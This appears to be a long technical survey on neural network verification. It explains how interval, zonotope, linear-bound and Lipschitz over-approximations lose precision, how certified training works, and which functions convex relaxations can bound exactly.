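# How loose over-approximations shape which AI behaviours can be certified

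## How bounds on a network are computed and why they are loose

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves as its makers require. Testing checks only a sample of inputs, while a proof covers every input in a region that usually contains infinitely many, such as all the images that differ slightly from a given photograph, or all the positions from which another aircraft might approach. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest in such guarantees to the discovery, a little over a decade ago, that image classifiers with good test scores change their answers after alterations too small to notice on a display.

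Nearly all the methods that work on networks of useful size rely on over-approximation. Finding the exact set of outputs that a region of inputs can produce takes too much computation, so the program computes a larger set of simple shape that certainly contains it. If the larger set contains no forbidden output, the network is safe on that region. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output. A method can therefore fail to certify a network that behaves safely. Which safe networks can be certified, and what a developer gives up by insisting on a certificate, depend on how the bounds work and where they lose precision.

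### What a proof covers

A specification states the property to prove by giving a set of inputs and the outputs allowed for them. In the notation of *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), the task is to show that N(X) lies inside ψ, where N is the network, X is the input region and ψ is the set of permitted outputs. The most studied specification is local robustness. In this case, X contains every input within some distance ε, the perturbation radius, of a given input, and ψ contains the outputs that leave the predicted class unchanged. The distance measure determines which inputs X contains. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any one coordinate, so every pixel of an image may vary by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, and lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest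 barely change.

Specifications can cover properties other than robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes some that require a database component to give a larger estimate for a larger input, and others that require a network predicting power flows not to break the physical limits of the grid by more than a set tolerance. Each of these properties covers only part of correct behaviour. Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can write down what it means to recognise a cat correctly, so nobody can prove that a network does it. A robustness certificate likewise guarantees only stability. If the model is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

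A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns one of three verdicts: proved, refuted or unknown. To refute a property, it must produce a counterexample, an input in the specified region whose output the specification forbids, which anyone can check by running the network. "Unknown" covers everything else, including a run that hits its time limit. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it proves every true property.

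Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "proved" whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because it returns "proved" for every property that holds. Such searches are the usual way to test robustness in practice, but they sometimes miss counterexamples. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified as an eight after a standard gradient-based attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. Exhaustive search then found an image within the same radius that the network classified as a two. Because a false proof is much worse than a missing one, the competition gives ten points for a correct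 proof or a valid counterexample, zero for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

Some methods are both sound and complete, but in the worst case their running time grows very rapidly with the size of the network. Over-approximation keeps soundness but gives up completeness. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes the result as a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

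Verifiers are proved sound for the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where even the order of additions can change a result. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that only particular hardware or software environments trigger, and the sound verifiers they tried failed to bound the behaviour of those networks when deployed.

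### Interval bounds

The simplest over-approximation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. The box of possible values at each layer can be described by its centre c and radius δ, both vectors with one entry per neuron. A linear layer Wx + b maps the centre to Wc + b and the radius to |W|δ, where |W| is the weight matrix W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Most modern networks follow the linear layer with a ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. Because the ReLU never decreases as its input grows, IBP applies it to both ends of each interval, turning [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

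At the last layer, the program compares the box with the specification. It has proved robustness if the lower bound on the right class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score. Gowal and colleagues get a slightly tighter test with no extra computation by merging the final linear layer with the specification and bounding the difference between scores directly. The whole method takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which is the main reason it is popular.

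These rules give the smallest possible box for any single layer. Over several layers the bounds can become loose, because a box treats its neurons as if they varied independently. Albarghouthi's example is a network that computes x and −x and adds them. Its output is always zero, but for inputs in [0, 1] IBP returns [−1, 1]. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a network with two layers of weights W₁ and W₂ and no ReLUs, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|δ, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|δ. IBP takes the absolute values of the weights before multiplying them, so positive and negative terms that would cancel in W₂W₁ add up instead.

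Now put a ReLU on each of the two neurons in Albarghouthi's network. The result is

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|,

the absolute value. On inputs in [−1, 1] its true range is [0, 1]. IBP gives both hidden neurons the interval [−1, 1], then [0, 1] after the ReLU, and adds these to get [0, 2]. An output of 2 would need x and −x to equal 1 at the same time. Take the specification "the output stays below 1.5". It is true with half a unit to spare, and IBP fails to prove it.

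The same thing happens with more realistic specifications. Mao and colleagues give an example of a small two-class network with inputs in the square [−1, 1]², where the wrong class's score is always at least 0.3 below the right one's. IBP's upper bound on the wrong score minus the right score is +0.6, so it can't rule out a misclassification. A single tight box around the true score difference would have proved the property, so the looseness came entirely from computing a new box after every layer.

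### Zonotopes and linear bounds

The obvious remedy is to record some of the dependence between neurons. A zonotope writes every neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise terms,

c₀ + c₁e₁ + … + cₘeₘ,

where each e may take any value in [−1, 1] and all neurons share the same e's. Linear layers act on the coefficients and lose nothing. If x is e₁, then −x is −e₁, and their sum is exactly zero.

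The ReLU introduces approximation. If a neuron's bounds l and u lie on the same side of zero, the ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, and the zonotope represents both cases exactly. Verification researchers call such a neuron stable. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a region that contains the bend in the ReLU's graph. DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, uses a parallelogram. Its slanted sides have slope λ = u/(u − l), the steepest that still covers the graph. The program multiplies the neuron's expression by λ, adds η = u(1 − λ)/2 to the constant, and adds a new noise term with coefficient η. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that this produces one extra noise term for every unstable ReLU in the network. Unstable neurons therefore increase both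 the computation and the error.

For the absolute value, both hidden neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and η = 0.25. The calculation runs:

- ReLU(x) becomes 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂
- ReLU(−x) becomes 0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃
- the sum is 0.5 + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which ranges over [0, 1]

The e₁ terms cancel and the bound comes out exact, so the zonotope proves that the output stays below 1.5.

Zonotopes do not always give better bounds than intervals. For ReLU(x) on its own, the zonotope expression above ranges over [−0.5, 1], whereas IBP gives the correct range, [0, 1]. This means IBP can prove that a ReLU's output is never negative, but the zonotope method cannot. Albarghouthi explains that the zonotope's parallelogram has a smaller area than the interval box but extends below zero, so neither region contains the other. Each method can certify some properties that the other cannot, so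 changing the method changes which networks pass.

CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods that apply the same rule to the ReLU, bound each neuron above and below by linear functions of the previous layer. To bound an output, the program works backwards from the end of the network, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower bound according to the sign of its coefficient. When only the inputs remain, it substitutes their range. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) calls this step backsubstitution. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the same as DeepZ's, λ(x − l), and the lower line is 0 if −l ≥ u and x otherwise. For the absolute value, the upper bounds 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5 sum to 1 and the lower bounds sum to 0, so these methods also return [0, 1].

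Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds of this sort are all convex relaxations, which replace each nonlinear step with a convex region around it. The more precise ones take a lot of memory and time, although they can now handle larger networks. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues reorganised the computation so that DeepPoly completes on VGG-16, an image network with 13.6 million neurons. None of the earlier implementations they compared completed on a network with more than about 968,000. Even when a run completes, the bounds it produces may still be too wide to prove anything.

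### Lipschitz certificates

One can also bound how fast the output changes, rather than tracking sets of values. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network, because each layer magnifies a change by at most its own constant. In the ℓ2 norm, a linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and the ReLU's constant is 1.

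The step from there to a certificate is short. Suppose a classifier turns an input into a vector of scores, one per class, with Lipschitz constant L. A perturbation of ℓ2 size r moves the score vector by at most L·r. The gap between two particular scores can shrink by at most √2 times that amount, the worst case being that one falls and the other rises equally. The prediction therefore cannot change for any perturbation smaller than

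margin / (√2·L),

where the margin is the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. Once L is known, Brau and colleagues note, the certificate costs a single run of the network, because the margin is already there in the output.

The bound is loose because L, the product of the layers' spectral norms, can be larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. In the absolute-value network, the first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x) and the last layer adds the pair. Each has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2, but the true constant of |x| is 1. The output at x = 0 is 0, so for inputs within 1 of that point, the product gives an output range of [−2, 2], which is too wide to prove that the output stays below 1.5. The true constant would give [−1, 1], which is narrow enough.

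This network can be turned into a classifier by using its output |x| as the score for class B and giving class A a constant score of 1.5. At x = 0 the margin is 1.5, and A wins at every distance up to 1.5. With L = 2, the certificate formula gives a radius of 0.53. With L = 1 it gives 1.06, which is still below 1.5 because the √2 in the formula allows for both scores moving when only one does. Using L = 2 halves the radius because the product combines each layer's worst case. The first layer produces vectors along (1, −1), but the last layer stretches most along (1, 1) and would send (1, −1) to zero if there were no ReLU between them. This is another form of the lost cancellation that loosens the interval bounds.

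In an ordinarily trained deep network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants tends to be far too large to give useful certified radii. Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1 by design, and train them for large margins.

### Splitting

After an "unknown" result, the verifier may still be able to prove the property by splitting the problem into smaller cases and bounding each one separately. In this example, it can split the interval [−1, 1] at zero. On [0, 1], the neuron that holds −x lies in [−1, 0], so its ReLU returns exactly 0 and IBP bounds the output by [0, 1]. On [−1, 0], the two neurons swap roles and the bound is again [0, 1]. Both upper bounds are below 1.5, so even IBP, the crudest method, now proves the property it could not prove on the whole interval.

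Branch and bound is the systematic version. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes it as a binary tree. The root is the original problem, and at each node the verifier picks one ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is a single linear formula, which is easy to check. A network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ such patterns, so the verifier has to avoid checking most of them individually. It can close a branch as soon as the bounds prove the property there, and it doesn't need to branch on stable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, combines backward linear bounds with this kind of search.

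Splitting a problem into enough cases can in principle make up for any amount of slack in the bounds, but looser bounds require more cases, and in practice there is a time limit. Faster computation can partly substitute for precision. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same input-splitting procedure with their faster version of DeepPoly and with an established implementation. The faster version proved 68 properties within a 25-second limit, while the established one timed out on those properties. A report that a network is not certifiable is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method and the time allowed.

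### One function, two networks

There is another way to write the absolute value:

2·ReLU(x) − x.

For positive x this is 2x − x, and for negative x it is 0 − x. As a network it has one ReLU and a skip connection, a path that carries the input around the ReLU, as in the residual networks common in image recognition. The two networks agree on every input, and no test of behaviour could tell them apart. The bounds on [−1, 1] differ:

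| Method | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2·ReLU(x) − x |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| IBP | [0, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Backward linear bounds (CROWN, DeepPoly) | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Lipschitz product | [−2, 2] | [−3, 3] |

(For the skip connection, the Lipschitz constants of the two paths add, which gives 2 + 1 = 3.)

Suppose the specification is "the output stays above −0.5". IBP proves it for the sum of two ReLUs but fails on the rewritten network. Backward linear bounds also fail on the rewritten network, because the fixed lower line 0 leaves nothing to cancel the term −x. A lower line of slope 0.5 would also be valid and would give the exact answer, and α,β-CROWN adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent for this sort of reason. The rewritten network also needs more splitting. One cut at zero was enough for IBP to show that the sum of ReLUs stays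 below 1.5, but for the rewritten network IBP still returns [−1, 2] on the positive half and needs further cuts there.

This also happens outside toy networks. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents a tool that rewrites the network in an existing verification problem, making stable neurons unstable while provably preserving the answer. The rewritten problems were significantly harder for leading verifiers. Whether a behaviour can be certified therefore depends on which network implements it, as well as on the verification method and time limit.

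Loose bounds do not necessarily favour simple, smooth behaviour. The absolute value is a very simple nonlinear function and never magnifies a change in its input, yet IBP overestimates its range by a factor of two. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds whole classifiers on a similar pattern. Each classifier pairs neurons that respond to the input with opposite signs, with biases chosen so that at least one of each pair is always active. A short proof shows that the classifier is robust, but a bound that treats the two neurons separately allows both to be off at once and fails to show this.

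The same authors also give a case that points the other way. They put a small stage of ReLUs in front of an arbitrary network, and this stage maps the entire input region to a single point. IBP is then exact on that region, however deep and irregular the rest of the network is, because all the ReLUs in the front stage are stable there and a box of zero width stays at zero width. The combined network is constant on the region, and so very simple there, but the example still shows that a network's size and complexity are poor guides to how well a method will bound it. It also shows that "simple" needs a definition before anyone can test whether bounds are tighter for simple networks.

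### Training for certificates

If two networks can share a behaviour but differ in how easy they are to certify, developers have a reason to look for the easier one, and most do so during training. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the data. A robust version would minimise the error on the worst input within the perturbation radius of each example, but computing that worst case exactly is generally intractable. Mao and colleagues sort the alternatives by whether they underestimate or overestimate the worst-case error. Adversarial training searches for a damaging perturbation and trains on whatever it finds, so it minimises an error at or below the true worst case. The resulting networks usually withstand attacks well but remain hard to certify. Certified training minimises a bound computed by a verifier, which is at or above the true worst case.

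Gowal and colleagues use a representative training method. They use the IBP bounds to build a pessimistic set of scores, with the right class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. The training loss is a weighted average of the usual loss on the actual scores and the same loss on the pessimistic ones. Training begins with all the weight on the actual scores and a radius of zero. The weight on the pessimistic scores then grows to about half of the total while the radius rises to its target. They found that optimisation was unstable without a schedule like this.

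Two percentages summarise a network trained in this way. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier also proves robust at a stated radius. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs for which the network is both correct and robust, and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack succeeds against 30 of those, and a verifier proves 40 robust. The network is then both correct and robust on between 40 and 60 images, and the 20 unresolved images may reflect loose bounds, a weak attack or both.

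A rise in certified accuracy is ambiguous for the same reason. The network may have become more robust, or it may only have become easier to bound. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and ease of certification are logically independent. A model trained on heavily varied data may be very hard to fool, with no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its margins may be so small that the certificates are worthless.

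Loose bounds could affect which behaviours get certified in three ways. First, they might rule out some functions altogether, because no network that computes them has tight bounds. Only a theorem can establish this. Second, they might push training towards networks on which the verifier's bound is tight but which fit the data less well. Controlled experiments can measure how much fit is lost. Third, developers who need certificates might adopt the layers and sizes that give tight bounds and drop the ones that don't. If so, the networks with the highest certified accuracy should look different from the networks people build only for performance.

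## Theorems on interval bounds and convex relaxations

When progress in certified training seemed to have stalled, researchers began to ask whether loose bounds rule out some functions altogether. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) started from results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The best network trained with interval bounds had a certified accuracy of 32% at a radius of 8/255, while ordinary networks had a clean accuracy above 95%. Either training was failing to find good certifiable networks, or no such networks existed.

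### Interval bounds can be almost exact

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that any continuous function can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are arbitrarily close to the function's true range. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose a tolerance δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box B in the set, the interval computed by interval bound propagation (IBP) lies inside [l − δ, u + δ] and contains [l + δ, u − δ], where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B. When B is a single point, the theorem reduces to the classical 1989 result that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

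The classical result gives no control over the bounds, which depend on how a network computes the function, as with the two networks for |x|. Take a ramp that equals 1 for negative x, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ways to write it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x in [0, 2], IBP bounds the sum by [−1, 2] and the nested version by its exact range, [0, 1]. The nested version's interval just before the outer ReLU is [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU cuts off the part below zero. A ReLU that clips at a level the true output never crosses removes slack from earlier layers. The positive results rely mostly on this kind of clipping.

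The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds one subnetwork per slice. Each subnetwork outputs 1 where f lies well above its slice and 0 where f lies well below, and clipping keeps its interval within [0, 1] on every box. The full network multiplies the sum of these outputs by δ/2 and adds the minimum of f. On a box where f ranges from l to u, slices well below l contribute their full height and slices well above u contribute nothing, and IBP computes both exactly. Slices between l and u contribute anything from nothing to their full height, which is also correct because f passes through all of them somewhere in the box. Only the two slices next to l and the two next to u can add error, so each end of the interval is off by at most δ.

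The subnetworks must output exactly 1 on large boxes as well as small ones. Baader, Mirman and Vechev therefore lay a fine grid over the inputs and assign a separate "bump" to each grid rectangle they need, including large rectangles that contain smaller ones. A bump is a small network that outputs 1 on its rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid line. If f lies well above the slice throughout a box, some rectangle encloses the box, and that rectangle's bump has the interval [1, 1] on the box. The other bumps can only increase the total, which is then clipped to 1.

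As an example, they apply the construction to −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2] with five slices. On the box [−1, 1], the cubic's true range is [−2, 2], and IBP returns [−2, 1.2]. The error of 0.8 is within this example's tolerance of 1.6. The interval is too narrow because IBP bounds the network, which only approximates the cubic.

Suppose a developer has an accurate network that a slow, complete verifier can prove robust. Because that network is a continuous function, the theorem implies that another network exists that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify about as well. Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if training fails to find such a network, either the chosen architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

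Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, gave a smaller construction that also covers other activation functions, the nonlinear steps between linear layers. It works for any activation that never decreases and levels off at both ends, such as the sigmoid, and for any activation that can be combined to build such a function. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and levels off. With m input dimensions, a bump takes 4m + 2 ReLUs, compared with 10m − 3 in the earlier construction.

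The construction needs very large networks because the number of bumps grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose the network takes greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, and the grid divides each pixel's range into two cells. A rectangle can cover the lower cell, the upper cell or both, independently for each of the 784 pixels, so there are 3⁷⁸⁴ rectangles, or about 10³⁷⁴. The construction may need a bump for a large share of them.

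A cleverer construction might need far fewer neurons, but Wang and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient procedure can turn every network with outputs between 0 and 1 into a network whose interval bounds are accurate to within δ, for any δ < 1/2. One run of IBP on the new network would give the range of the old one to within δ, and approximating the range that closely is NP-hard. This is because a network can encode a logical formula so that its maximum lies above 1/2 + δ if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at or below 1/2 − δ if none does. For δ ≥ 1/2 the problem is trivial, because the answer 1/2 is always close enough. The result concerns the worst case over all networks, so certifiable networks for ordinary image tasks might still be easy to find.

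### Three points on a line

Two years later, the same three researchers published a theorem that seems to contradict the first. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider a dataset of three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. The sign of the network's output gives its prediction. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around all of them at any radius below 1. They call a network completely provable if IBP proves the right sign on [x − ε, x + ε] for each of the three points x and every ε below 1. They prove that no ReLU network of any depth or shape is completely provable on this dataset. Yet a network with two ReLUs can compute 1 − |x|, which has the right sign on all of these intervals.

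The proof assumes that a completely provable network f exists. Its output is positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is exactly 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, the IBP interval for some smaller range strictly between those inputs also contains that output. The IBP interval for some range [a, b] inside (−1, 1) therefore contains 0, although the true outputs there are all positive. An interval around 0 with some radius below 1 covers [a, b], and at that radius IBP cannot prove that the output is positive.

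The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows where the shared value comes from. The two ReLUs output (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. Both pairs add up to 1, and so does their midpoint (½, ½). No input produces this midpoint, since at least one of the ReLUs always outputs 0. But on the inputs [−½, ½], IBP gives each ReLU the interval [0, ½], and the resulting box has (½, ½) as a corner. The output interval therefore contains 0, so IBP certifies x = 0 only at radii below ½, although the true radius is 1.

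The general proof follows the same pattern. Two inputs with a common output must merge at some step, either in an addition or in a ReLU that sends both to zero. In either case, the midpoint of the two merging values gives the same result and lies strictly inside the box around them. A further lemma traces such a box back through the earlier layers to a smaller range of inputs. The argument requires a monotone activation. If a network could use absolute value as an activation, IBP would bound 1 − |x| exactly. In preliminary experiments, however, Mirman and colleagues found that such activations made networks no easier to train or certify.

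With only one hidden layer, the limits are much stricter. In their second theorem, the data points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes. IBP must prove the right sign within a distance α of every point, and the output at the point itself must be exactly +1 or −1. No ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this for 2/α + 5 or more points, which is 9 points at α = 0.5 and 25 at α = 0.1. Such a network can still be robust on these points, because it can compute a zigzag of straight lines through them, which has the right sign at every radius below 1.

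The obstacle is that a one-hidden-layer network cannot cancel the slack from neurons that are already on. As x increases, the network can change its slope by turning on a ReLU, which then stays on for every larger x. To turn a slope of +1 into −1, it needs a neuron that contributes −2, and to turn back, one that contributes +2. The true slope is the sum of these contributions and stays at ±1, but the width of the IBP interval depends on the sum of their absolute values, 1 + 2 + 2 + …, which grows with every reversal. Having some neurons turn on as x decreases instead only slows this growth. Mirman and colleagues prove that with ⌈κ⌉ + 5 points, however the neurons are arranged, the absolute slopes of those active at one end of the row add up to more than κ. Setting κ = 2/α makes the interval around some point too wide to exclude zero.

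A second hidden layer removes this limit because it allows clipping. The network can have a steep ramp halfway between each pair of neighbouring points, clipped to exactly 0 on one side and exactly 1 on the other. Adding and subtracting suitable multiples of these ramps gives a wave that alternates between +1 and −1. IBP is exact on any interval that avoids the ramps, so a certificate at α = 0.5 is available for any finite number of points.

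### How the two results fit together

Clipped ramps also show why the three-point theorem is compatible with the approximation theorem. Let

c(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(50(x − 0.99))).

The function c(x) is 0 up to x = 0.99, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from x = 1.01 onwards. The network ½ − c(x) − c(−x) is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so it classifies the three points correctly. IBP certifies all three at a radius of 0.99, because c(x) and c(−x) are both constant within that distance of each point. Certification of the middle point fails once the radius reaches 0.995. A steeper rise in c brings this limit closer to 1, but by the three-point theorem no network can bring it to 1.

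For each radius below 1, IBP can certify some network, but it cannot certify the same network at every such radius. In the approximation theorem, the designer chooses the tolerance before the network, which always leaves some slack to absorb the error in the bounds. Complete provability fixes the network first and then requires a proof at every radius up to the boundary, where the slack shrinks to zero.

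A corollary by Wang and colleagues shows the role of slack in certifying classifiers. Suppose a continuous classifier is robust at radius ε around a finite set of points, and its output never equals the decision threshold in those neighbourhoods. Its output then stays at least some positive distance from the threshold throughout them. Choosing δ below that distance gives a network that makes the same predictions on the points and that IBP proves robust at radius ε.

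Mirman and colleagues offer their theorems as an explanation for the accuracy gap between certified and ordinary networks. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for this because benchmarks measure robustness at one fixed radius. The theorem does not rule out certification at any fixed radius smaller than half the distance to the nearest point of another class. The one-hidden-layer theorem applies at small radii, but image classifiers have more than one hidden layer.

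Even the boundary case disappears on a computer, because there is a largest floating-point number below 1 and a single network can cover every radius up to it. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, with its values rounded to floating-point numbers, there is a floating-point network that computes the rounded function exactly and has exact IBP bounds on every box. The function can be arbitrarily discontinuous, since there are only finitely many inputs and boxes to fit. The theorem holds even for networks with no nonlinear activation, because rounding errors make their supposedly linear layers slightly nonlinear.

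Hwang and colleagues needed a new construction because the ones for real numbers break under rounding. For example, Baader, Mirman and Vechev use a subnetwork that returns the smaller of two numbers, but in floating-point arithmetic it returns 0 when given 1 and a sufficiently small positive number. Like the theorems for real numbers, the floating-point result shows that a network exists but gives no way to train one.

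### Tighter bounds on single neurons

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which functions have exact bounds under relaxations tighter than intervals. A function has exact bounds if some finite ReLU network computes it with no approximation error and the relaxation's bounds for that network equal the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. The paper considers continuous piecewise-linear functions, whose graphs consist of finitely many flat pieces joined without gaps, because ReLU networks compute such functions.

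A piecewise-linear function of one variable can be written as a network with exact IBP bounds on every input interval if and only if the function is monotone. A rising function is a constant plus a sum of rising clipped ramps. On any interval, all the ramps are lowest at the left end and highest at the right end, so adding their separate minima and maxima gives the true range. A trained network also needs a suitable pattern of signs in its weights for its bounds to be exact. A function that rises and then falls takes some value twice and stays above it in between. By the shared-value argument, the IBP bounds include that value on some input interval where the function never reaches it.

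Backward linear bounds such as DeepPoly can also express convex functions, whose slope never decreases from left to right. Baader, Müller and colleagues analyse versions of DeepPoly that use the same lower line for every unstable ReLU. When that line is 0, the bounds are exact if the network is built outward from the function's minimum, with ReLUs that turn on as x moves away from it. Each ReLU's lower line then gives the correct value at the lowest point of the interval. The upper lines meet the function at both ends of the interval, and a convex function has its maximum at one of them. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has this form. The rewrite 2·ReLU(x) − x does not, which explains why DeepPoly's bounds for it were loose in the earlier comparison.

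The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, 0 and x, and the sloping upper line. These three lines enclose the ReLU's graph in the smallest possible convex region, so no relaxation that treats neurons one at a time can be tighter. Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that, for functions of one variable, the triangle relaxation can express the same two classes, monotone and convex, but gives exact bounds for many more networks. Under DeepPoly with the lower line at 0, each convex function has exactly one network of the form "constant plus a sum of ReLUs" with exact bounds. Under the triangle relaxation, each ReLU may turn on in either direction, given a suitable linear term, so the number of such networks doubles with every bend in the function, and both networks for |x| are included. Baader, Müller and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore reach better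 networks, if the optimisation problems can be overcome.

With two variables, no single-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds for even the simple function max(x, y). The obvious network for it is y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y range over [0, 1], x − y lies in [−1, 1], and the triangle relaxation's upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, while the true maximum is 1. At that corner the ReLU's input and output are both 0, but the relaxation allows an output of up to ½.

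Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that no other finite network for max(x, y) avoids loose triangle bounds. Their proof takes a neighbourhood of a point on the diagonal x = y, small enough that every neuron either stays on one side of zero or switches exactly on the diagonal. There, the triangle bounds for any network are no tighter than those for a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y). The only function of that form that equals max(x, y) is y + ReLU(x − y), whose bounds are loose. They found the result surprising because max(x, y) increases in both inputs, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range.

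### What a failure of exactness costs

Exactness is a requirement on all boxes at once, whereas a specification concerns a single input region. Suppose the specification is that max(x, y) stays at or below 1 for inputs in [0, 1]. The network y + ReLU(x − y) fails, with its bound of 1.5. Now clip the output at 1:

1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)).

On these inputs the clipped network computes the same function, and IBP returns exactly [0, 1]. Adding one more ReLU therefore lets even IBP, the crudest method, prove the specification.

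The clip does not help on smaller boxes. If x and y range over [0, ½], the output never comes near 1, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75 although the true maximum is 0.5. A clip at 0.5 would fix this but would also change the function for larger inputs. The impossibility theorem rules out a single network with exact bounds on all boxes, but it does not prevent any particular bound from being proved. For any chosen δ, the approximation theorem gives a network whose IBP intervals for max(x, y) are within δ of the exact ones on all boxes. The triangle relaxation is at least as tight as IBP on every network, so its bounds are also within δ.

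The clip above works because someone already knew that the maximum was 1, but in practice developers have no such known answer to design their networks around. On trained networks, even the triangle relaxation usually certifies substantially fewer inputs than withstand attack.

### Bounding several neurons together

The triangle relaxation overestimates max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) because it does not capture the connection between ReLU(x − y) and y. A multi-neuron relaxation can capture it by enclosing several neurons in one joint convex region. For inputs in [0, 1], it can include the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds because x and y are at most 1. Adding y to both sides gives max(x, y) ≤ 1, which is the exact upper bound. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) works through this example and extends it to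 the maximum of any number of inputs.

Baader, Müller and colleagues showed that multi-neuron relaxations can express every piecewise-linear function of one variable using a single hidden layer. The table gives the results for all the relaxations. A "yes" means that every function in the class has at least one network with exact bounds.

| Relaxation | Monotone, one variable | Convex, one variable | All piecewise-linear, one variable | max(x, y) |
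|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly, fixed lower line | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Multi-neuron relaxations are still incomplete. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove this with a small network whose input x lies in [−1, 1]. Its first layer outputs the pair (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x)). As x increases, the pair moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1), tracing a bent line. Any convex region that contains the bent line also contains the straight line between its ends, including the point (1, ½), which no input produces. From a pair (u, v), the rest of the network computes

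2|u − 1| + 2|v − ½|.

This is 0 at (1, ½) but at least 1 everywhere on the bent line. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore returns a lower bound of 0 or less, although the true minimum is 1. Increasing the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

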